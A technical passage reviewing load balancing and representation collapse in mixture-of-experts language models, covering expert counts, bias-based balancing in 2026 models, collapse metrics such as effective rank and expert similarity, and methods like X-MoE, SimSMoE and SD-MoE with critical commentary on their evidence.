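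One way to loosen the restriction is to add shared experts, which process every token and can take over common skills. *OLMoE* compared a layer that used 4 of 32 experts with one that used a shared expert and 3 of 31 others. The layer with the shared expert did slightly worse. Its router could choose from only 4,495 combinations of experts instead of 35,960, and this reduction may have outweighed the benefit of sharing.

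*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes preventing collapse from keeping the hardware evenly busy. The model may need to use some experts more than others, even though the hardware needs even loads. Running extra copies of the busiest experts on other processors can keep the hardware busy without forcing the router to send every expert the same load.

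### More and smaller experts

Splitting experts into smaller ones gives the router more combinations to choose from. At constant size and computation, *OLMoE* scored around 10% higher on two benchmarks with 4 of 32 experts active than with 1 of 8. Increasing this to 8 of 64 added only 1–2%.

Recent models have hundreds of experts but activate only a small fraction of them for each token. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a model that uses 8 of 384 experts for each token. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, lists 896 experts with 16 active.

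An expert's load is highest when it receives every token, so the largest possible excess over the mean is $N/k - 1$, which grows as the fraction of active experts falls. The last column below gives the estimated excess that would arise by chance with a perfectly fair router in a sample of 4,096 independent tokens.

| Model | Experts | Active | Largest possible excess | Excess from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
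| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 7 | 0.1 |
| Neitemeier and colleagues | 256 | 6 | 42 | 0.3 |
| Marin 535B-A23B | 384 | 8 | 47 | 0.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 55 | 0.4 |

A model with more experts can become much more unbalanced, and you need a larger sample to tell real imbalance from chance. But it is not necessarily less balanced, since Fedus and colleagues saw no link between the number of experts and the share of dropped tokens when the balancing loss was strong enough.

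*MoE World Tour* says that some layers are hard to balance when the number of experts is large. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, fixed-step bias updates work poorly with nearly a thousand experts because small steps adapt too slowly and large ones make the load oscillate.

Shazeer and colleagues trained models with up to 131,072 experts on 100 billion words of news. Perplexity fell from 40.4 with 32 experts to 28.9 with 65,536, then rose to 29.2 with 131,072. With 4 experts active per word, the average expert in the largest model was trained on about 3 million words, compared with 12.5 billion in the 32-expert model. Too little training per expert is a plausible reason for the rise, but we can't tell from perplexity alone whether some experts had also stopped receiving words.

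Memory layers are an extreme case of the same idea. Each unit is a slot that holds a single learned vector, and the layer reads the few slots that best match the token. If a layer has a million slots and reads 32 per token, each slot's even share is 32 reads per million tokens. Detecting a slot used at a hundredth of this rate takes about 9 million independent tokens, by the same rule as for neurons. An ordinary training batch is too small, so the counts must accumulate over many batches. The closest measured cases are the codebooks and wide autoencoders described earlier, which can lose most of their units.

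### Balancing methods in 2026 models

The models described in 2026 mostly use biases rather than a balancing loss. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (January 2026) describes a model with 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active per token. The model adjusts biases and uses no auxiliary loss. Its developers chose fewer, larger experts, citing evidence that such designs are more efficient and stable when the load is not perfectly even.

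Marin 535B-A23B finished its main training on 18 trillion tokens in November 2026. It has 384 ordinary experts and two shared ones, and uses quantile balancing, with the quantiles estimated from a histogram. It uses experts from the first layer on, even though early layers have a reputation for being hard to balance.

Kimi K3 likewise has two shared experts, a sigmoid router and quantile balancing, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Its developers combine token counts from all processors into one histogram, so the biases reflect the global batch. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that even after this balancing, some processors can be briefly overloaded. Kimi K3's training system therefore also makes temporary copies of busy experts.

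## Testing for and reducing representation collapse

A router can spread tokens evenly over experts that all compute the same function. Suppose a developer copies one feed-forward block eight times, and the router sends each token to one of the copies at random. No expert is dead, the effective number of experts is 8 and the coefficient of variation is 0, but the layer computes exactly what the single block did and takes eight times the memory. Load-balancing losses cannot detect this because they depend only on where the router sends tokens.

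Finding collapse therefore requires measuring the activations themselves. Hidden states may occupy too few dimensions, experts may produce the same outputs, or tokens may cluster around the vectors that the router uses to identify experts.

### Effective rank of the hidden states

The hidden states of $n$ tokens form a matrix with one row per token and $d$ columns. After subtracting the average row, one computes the singular values $\sigma_i$, which give the strength of each independent direction. The effective rank is the effective number of these directions:

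$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

If the singular values are 10, 1, 1 and 1, their shares of the total are 10/13, 1/13, 1/13 and 1/13. The entropy of these shares is 0.79, so the effective rank is about 2.2, although the matrix has four independent directions. Four equal singular values would give an effective rank of exactly 4.

Other definitions give different numbers for the same matrix. Using squared singular values gives 1.2 for the example. *Mixture-of-Experts as Soft Clustering* (2026) counts the directions needed to cover 90% of the variance, which gives 1 for the example. The paper applies this count separately to each expert's tokens, weighted by the router, to measure how varied that expert's inputs are.

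The sample needs many more tokens than dimensions. For purely random data, the effective rank is about 80% of $d$ with as many tokens as dimensions, and about 99% with ten times as many. A hidden state of 768 numbers therefore needs at least 7,700 tokens, from many documents. Even with enough tokens, a low effective rank may have causes other than the router. Hidden states vary more in some directions than others in any model trained on text, and effective rank also fell in the continual-learning experiments, which had no experts. The right baseline is a dense model of the same width, trained on the same data.

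### Similarity between experts

Comparing two experts requires their outputs on the same tokens, but the router normally sends each token to only a few experts. Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, solved this by running each model twice. They first ran it normally and stored every layer's output. In the second run, they switched on all the experts and fed each layer the stored output of the layer before it. Each expert therefore processed realistic inputs that the extra experts in earlier layers could not affect. The main sample had about 1,100 tokens, and they repeated the test on over 80,000 more, including mathematics and code.

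They compared outputs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. For averages over many tokens they used $1-\arccos(\cos\theta)/\pi$, which has a baseline of 0.5 for unrelated vectors. But the paper describes some averages as close to zero, which would fit the plain cosine but not this formula.

Comparing weights is cheaper because it needs no data, but it can miss copies. Take two experts whose incoming weights are

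$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

As lists of four numbers, they have a cosine similarity of 0. But they contain the same two neurons in a different order, so the two experts compute the same function if their outgoing weights are in the matching order. Lo and colleagues therefore also reordered the neurons to find the best match before comparing.

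The three models gave different results. In Mixtral, which uses its experts almost evenly, the experts' weights had similarities of 0.2 to 0.4 with each other and about 0.6 with the feed-forward block of Mistral 7B, a dense model from the same developer. If each expert were that block plus its own unrelated changes, the similarity between experts would be about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, which fits the suggestion that Mixtral's experts began as copies of one block. In DeepSeekMoE, which was trained from scratch, the similarities of both weights and outputs were near zero, except for outputs in the last layer.

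The weights of Grok-1's experts were almost unrelated, even after reordering, but the experts' outputs were very similar on every token of a short test sentence. Lo and colleagues suspect that each expert, with 32,768 hidden neurons, is large enough to learn everything it needs. One sentence is limited evidence, but it is enough to show that different weights do not prove different functions.

High output similarity also needs a control. If all experts add the same constant vector to every token, their outputs will look alike even if everything else about them differs. Comparing one expert's output on a token with another expert's output on a different token tests for this. If the similarity is just as high, it comes from the constant and not from a shared computation. Another option, from *Mixture-of-Experts as Soft Clustering*, is to compare the experts' average Jacobians. These matrices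 describe how small changes in the input change the output, so an added constant does not affect them.

### Clustering around expert vectors

Chi and colleagues group tokens by the expert that receives them and compare the spread within groups to the spread between them:

$$\text{RC} = \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\, \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big).$$

$\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the hidden states within groups, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the group averages, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions in which the averages do not vary. In one dimension, RC is the variance within groups divided by the variance between them. A lower value means tighter clusters, which Chi and colleagues interpret as more collapse.

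Some clustering is desirable because a router has to send similar tokens to the same expert. RC is therefore most informative when tracked over time on the same text, together with the effective rank.

| Test | Sample | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | At least ten tokens per dimension, from many documents | Dense model of the same width |
| Similarity of experts' outputs | The same tokens through every expert, from several subjects | Outputs on mismatched tokens |
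| Clustering (RC) | Many tokens for every expert, the same ones at each checkpoint | The same tokens in random groups of the same sizes |

### How routing could narrow the hidden states

Chi and colleagues argue that routing itself causes collapse. Let $h$ be a token's hidden state, with $d$ numbers, and $r_j$ the router's vector for expert $j$. The router computes the scores $s_j = h\cdot r_j$ and sends the token to the expert $k$ with the highest score. The layer's output is

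$$h' = h + S_k F_k(h), \qquad S_k = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)},$$

where $F_k(h)$ is the expert's output.

A small change $\Delta h$ affects $h'$ in three ways. It passes straight through the first term, it changes the expert's output, and it changes the weight $S_k$:

$$\Delta h' = \Delta h + S_k J_k\,\Delta h + F_k(h)\,\Delta S_k ,$$

where $J_k$ is the expert's Jacobian. The weight depends on $h$ only through the scores, so

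$$\Delta S_k = \sum_j S_k(\delta_{kj}-S_j)\; r_j\cdot\Delta h ,$$

where $\delta_{kj}$ is 1 if $j=k$ and 0 otherwise. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h'$, the gradient with respect to $h$ is therefore

$$\nabla_h L = (I + S_kJ_k)^{\top} g \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j\, r_j, \qquad c_j = S_k(\delta_{kj}-S_j)\,\big(F_k(h)\cdot g\big).$$

The sum on the right is the router's contribution. It is a combination of $N$ expert vectors, so it can move hidden states in at most $N$ of the $d$ dimensions, or 32 of 768 in Chi and colleagues' model.

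The router's part also has a simple direction. The coefficients $c_j$ add up to zero, and the sum equals

$$S_k\,\big(F_k(h)\cdot g\big)\Big(r_k - \sum_j S_j r_j\Big),$$

which points along the line from the weighted average of the expert vectors to the chosen one. Training moves against the gradient. If the expert's output reduces the loss, $F_k(h)\cdot g$ is negative and the hidden state moves towards $r_k$. Tokens that share a useful expert are thus pulled the same way. If the expert's output increases the loss, they are pushed away from it.

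### Limits of the argument

The rest of the gradient has no such restriction, because its first term, $g$, can point in any of the 768 dimensions. The derivation therefore describes a tendency and sets no upper limit on the rank of the hidden states. The strength of this tendency depends on the relative size of the two parts of the gradient, which the derivation doesn't determine. The optimiser also changes hidden states only indirectly, through the weights of earlier layers, which all tokens share.

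The argument also needs $N$ to be much smaller than $d$. DeepSeekMoE meets this condition within each layer, with 64 experts and a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. But it has 27 such layers, compared with one in Chi and colleagues' model. Each layer has its own expert vectors, so together the routers could pull the hidden state in up to about 1,700 directions. Kimi K3 has 896 experts per layer, which would impose no limit on a hidden state of 768 numbers, although larger models have wider hidden states.

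### Routing in a small, normalised space

Chi and colleagues' remedy, X-MoE, changes how the router computes its scores. It first projects the hidden state into a small space with a learned matrix $W$, then uses cosine similarity:

$$s_i = \frac{(Wh)\cdot r_i}{\lVert Wh\rVert\,\lVert r_i\rVert}.$$

Dividing by the lengths stops an expert from receiving tokens merely because its vector is long. The scores now lie between −1 and 1, so the router also divides them by a learned temperature. Without it, the router could not weight some experts much more heavily than others.

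The researchers tested this in their 12-layer, 32-expert Transformer with a routing dimension of 16. They trained it to fill in missing words in 94 languages, then fine-tuned it on English examples of seven tasks from XTREME, a benchmark that tests the fine-tuned model in other languages. They tried two ways of weighting the chosen expert, a softmax over all scores and a sigmoid of the highest score.

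| Model | Perplexity | XTREME average |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 23.51 | 61.4 |
| Softmax, ordinary router | 19.02 | 63.8 |
| Softmax, X-MoE | 18.72 | 65.3 |
| Sigmoid, ordinary router | 19.59 | 64.1 |
| Sigmoid, X-MoE | 19.12 | 65.0 |

X-MoE did better in both versions, but part of its gain on XTREME came from freezing the router and the experts during fine-tuning, not from how the router computes its scores. Chi and colleagues froze them because the small datasets made routing inconsistent. Their ablation of the sigmoid version separates the effects of the two changes. The table gives accuracy on XNLI, which tests logical inference, and the F1 score on MLQA, which tests question answering.

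| Router | XNLI, not frozen | XNLI, frozen | MLQA, not frozen | MLQA, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.2 | 71.6 | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| X-MoE | 71.7 | 72.2 | 63.9 | 64.3 |

Freezing adds 0.4 to 0.5 points with either router, and the new router adds 0.5 to 0.7 points with or without freezing. Freezing therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the combined gain on these two tasks. The sigmoid scores on XTREME match those of the unfrozen ordinary router and the frozen X-MoE, so that comparison mixes the effects of freezing and the new router. Perplexity drops before fine-tuning, so freezing cannot explain that improvement.

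The number of dimensions probably doesn't explain why X-MoE reduces collapse either. In X-MoE, the router's gradient reaches the hidden state only through the projection $W$, which confines it to 16 dimensions instead of 32. If confinement were the main problem, X-MoE should have made collapse worse. Raising the routing dimension to 128 also lowered XNLI accuracy from 72.2% to 71.2%. These results fit better with Chi and colleagues' other explanation, that the projection keeps hidden states from being drawn directly towards expert vectors.

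In the researchers' measurements, RC fell steadily during training with the ordinary router, though not to zero, and rose with X-MoE. In two-dimensional maps, tokens were mixed together with the ordinary router and formed clear clusters with X-MoE. The researchers also count this as evidence of less collapse, but the maps are not comparable because they show full hidden states for one model and projected ones for the other.

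Steadier routing may explain some of the benefit. After the first 15,000 steps, X-MoE switched far fewer tokens to different experts between checkpoints than the ordinary router did.

### Shared tokens and similar experts

*SimSMoE* (Do, Le and Tran, 2024) compares the experts' outputs, rather than hidden states, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how similarly two experts arrange the same tokens. It is 1 if the arrangements match, even if one expert's outputs are a rotated version of the other's. In a small model with two experts active per token, pairs of experts that shared more tokens had more similar outputs.

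This correlation could run in either direction. Training on the same tokens may make experts alike, but experts that are already alike may also suit the same tokens. A theorem in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* supports the first explanation. If expert $i$ has weight $\pi_i$ on a token and no expert's gradient is longer than $G$, the overlap between the experts' updates is at most

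$$G^2\Big(1-\sum_i \pi_i^2\Big).$$

The limit is $0.5\,G^2$ for two experts with equal weights and $0.18\,G^2$ for a 90–10 split. Since this is only an upper limit, experts can share tokens and still learn different things.

SimSMoE adds a penalty on similar pairs. It works as follows:

1. Count the tokens that each pair of experts shares, and use the counts to pick pairs that may have collapsed.
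2. At set intervals, compute the CKA of their outputs. A small network first reduces the outputs to about as many dimensions as there are experts, because CKA drifts towards 1 in high dimensions.
3. If the result exceeds a threshold, add it to the training loss. A threshold of 0.5 is a good starting value.

Do and colleagues tested three architectures, with 28 to 134 million parameters, and three kinds of router on two character-level text datasets. The method lowered the error in all 18 comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.03 bits per character from starting values between 1.10 and 1.27. Accuracy after fine-tuning rose in all 12 comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.8 points. The consistency is encouraging, but the gains in prediction are tiny, and the method had extra settings to tune. They also argue that performance can never fall below that of the unmodified model, because the penalty acts only on pairs of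 similar experts. That doesn't follow, since the penalty can separate experts whose similarity was useful.

### Discrete representations

*On the Role of Discrete Representation in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Do, Pham and colleagues, 2024) introduces VQMoE, a model that replaces part of the router with a codebook. Each token's best match among $K$ codebook entries determines its expert. During pretraining, a learned gate combines that expert's output with the output of an ordinary mixture-of-experts layer. Fine-tuning uses only the codebook path, which saves 28% of the computation.

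The paper extends Chi and colleagues' derivation to show that, with a codebook, the restricted part of the gradient can use $N+K+2$ directions instead of $N$. A large enough codebook would therefore remove the restriction, but the model worked best with as many codebook entries as experts, which only about doubles the number of directions. The paper also treats the restriction as proof of collapse, although the rest of the gradient is unrestricted, as it is in Chi and colleagues' derivation.

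The design can even reduce diversity. In the paper's formulation, the expert on the codebook path receives the codebook vector instead of the token's hidden state, so that path gives the same output for all tokens with the same code. Only the other paths can produce different outputs for these tokens.

VQMoE was slightly better at predicting text. With 210 million parameters, perplexity on Wikipedia articles fell from 24.02 to 23.85 in one architecture and from 32.30 to 31.98 in another. The improvement was larger after fine-tuning, where accuracy on a 77-class task rose from 80.2% to 85.3% in the first architecture. The direct evidence of less collapse is a two-dimensional plot of the experts' representations, which the paper acknowledges loses information.

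### Training experts to give different outputs

More recent work mostly penalises similarity between experts directly. *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds two terms to the usual balancing loss. The first penalises, for each token, the projection of each chosen expert's output onto the others' outputs. The second rewards variation in the router's weights, to produce clearer routing decisions.

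They fine-tuned three models with about 16 billion parameters on 6,000 examples for each of 11 benchmarks. Overlap between experts fell by up to 45%, and the load stayed as even as with the balancing loss alone. The method scored highest in 29 of 33 comparisons with four other training methods. On GSM8k, for example, Moonlight-16B-A3B reached 87.6%, compared with 82.3% with the balancing loss alone and 84.6% with the next-best method. These results may not apply to pretraining, because the models were fine-tuned on narrow data.

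Training can lower a loss of this kind by shrinking the outputs instead of changing the angle between them. If two outputs $a$ and $b$ meet at an angle $\theta$, the squared projection of $a$ onto $b$ is $\lVert a\rVert^2\cos^2\theta$, so halving $a$ cuts the penalty by three quarters even if the angle stays the same. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) warns that outputs can shrink to zero under an orthogonality loss, and avoids this by rescaling each expert's outputs to a fixed size before comparing them.

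Perpendicular outputs may not be the right goal. *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (2025) argues that they do not make experts specialised, because an expert can still respond strongly to tokens meant for others. Its method instead trains router vectors and experts to match each other. The router vectors in its experiments were already nearly perpendicular, mostly at 81° to 99°, so pushing them further apart would have achieved little.

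In a larger model, most scores improved slightly. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B with and without its specialisation losses. With them, MMLU rose from 79.0% to 79.9% and GSM8k from 93.3% to 94.2%, while the humanities part of MMLU fell from 75.9% to 75.4%. The largest gain was on the programming test HumanEval, which rose from 92.1% to 95.7%, or six more of its 164 problems solved.

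### Penalties on weights and routing

Pushing the experts' weights apart is simpler but does not seem to work. *Geometric Regularization in MoEs* (Kim, 2026) added a penalty on the squared cosine similarity between the weights of each pair of experts. The model had about 130 million parameters and 8 experts per layer, 2 of them active.

Without the penalty, the average squared similarity was 0.0005 for weights and 0.57 for the outputs of experts that processed the same token. Strengthening the penalty left output similarity between 0.56 and 0.59 but raised weight similarity up to fivefold. Perplexity hardly changed, falling by 0.9% on one dataset and rising by 0.9% on another. The penalty was meant to reduce weight similarity, so the increase suggests that something else went wrong in training, which makes the experiment a poor test of what more distinct weights would do. The baseline still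 confirms what Grok-1 showed, that nearly unrelated weights can give very similar outputs.

He and colleagues penalise overlap in routing instead. They record which tokens each expert received as a string of zeros and ones, and penalise pairs of experts whose strings differ in few places. With $k$ of $N$ experts active, each token makes exactly $k(N-k)$ pairs differ, so the total difference is fixed and the penalty can only spread it more evenly over the pairs. This stops two experts from always working on the same tokens, but the eight copies in the opening example would incur little penalty because they never share a token, even though they compute the same function.

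### Evidence from larger models

Experts can also learn the same things from different tokens. *SD-MoE* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) split the experts' weight matrices in Qwen and DeepSeek models into independent directions, ordered by strength. The strongest 1% of directions were similar across experts, scoring about 0.8 on a measure that reports only the best-aligned pair, while the rest scored about 0.1. Two random sets of 20 directions in a 2,048-dimensional space would score a little under 0.2. In the DeepSeek model, the shared 1% held over 30% of the total squared strength.

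They trace this to the inputs. The gradient of an expert's weight matrix is a sum of products of error signals and token vectors. All tokens share a few strong directions, so those directions dominate every expert's gradient, regardless of which tokens it receives. Nearly every token activates these directions, and they respond strongly to word order, so they probably carry general grammar that any expert needs, but storing it many times is wasteful.

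SD-MoE splits each expert's matrix into a common part, which has eight directions and is stored once for all experts, and the expert's own part, which training keeps perpendicular to the common part. In models that Huang and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens, this raised average accuracy on eight tasks and slowed training by about 5%.

| Model | Ordinary experts | SD-MoE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek design, 2 billion parameters | 50.5% | 51.5% |
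| Qwen design, 2 billion parameters | 50.5% | 54.0% |
| Qwen design, 7 billion parameters | 55.3% | 57.2% |

The similarity between experts' strongest directions fell below 0.1, but largely because the design moves what they share into a part that they all still use. The new models could also be trained at learning rates up to four times higher, so easier training may account for some of the gain.

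Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, offer another explanation for tokens clustering around expert vectors. A score is the product $h\cdot r_i$, so its gradient with respect to the hidden state points along the expert vector, and its gradient with respect to the expert vector points along the hidden state. Chi and colleagues considered the first effect. The second makes each expert vector a running summary of the tokens its expert receives. Clusters can therefore form because the expert vectors move towards the tokens, even if the hidden states remain as varied as before.

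The usual balancing loss weakens this link because it changes every expert vector on every token. Although it is meant to even out expert use, it can also make the router's vectors less diverse. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each, one with this loss and one with biases. The average similarity between router vectors was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 with biases.

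They also built a router without learned weights, which sends each token to the experts whose past tokens it most resembles. It balanced the load better than a learned router with biases (largest excess 0.037 versus 0.084), and perplexity rose only from 15.01 to 15.40. Clustering is therefore a large part of what a good router does. No gradient flows into this router's decisions, so if a learned router's pull on hidden states were very harmful, removing it might have lowered perplexity. But the new router is also less flexible, which could hide such a benefit. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would compare the effective rank of hidden states in a large mixture-of-experts model and a matching dense one.

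Compression is a practical way to test the experts themselves in the largest models. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) removed half of the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and from Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Coding accuracy fell by at most 2 points. This result alone might suggest that half of the experts were copies.

Merging experts, however, worked worse than removing them. If two experts $i$ and $j$ were identical, one could replace both at no cost. If they differ, a merged expert has to use a fixed mixture of the two, while the original router varied the mixture from token to token. Under simplifying assumptions, the resulting error is approximately

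$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g_i+g_j)^2\big]\cdot \text{Var}(r)\cdot \mathbb{E}\,\lVert F_i - F_j\rVert^2 ,$$

where $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the router's weights and $r = g_i/(g_i+g_j)$ is the first expert's share. The error is zero if the experts are the same or the mixture never changes.

The researchers also recorded each expert's average output on 65,536 tokens of web text. In models with many small experts, such as Qwen3, these outputs were fairly close together in early layers and far apart in late ones, and merging pulled them towards the centre. Most of the removed experts were therefore probably not copies of others. They may be unnecessary for writing code, but deleting them could do more harm on other tasks.
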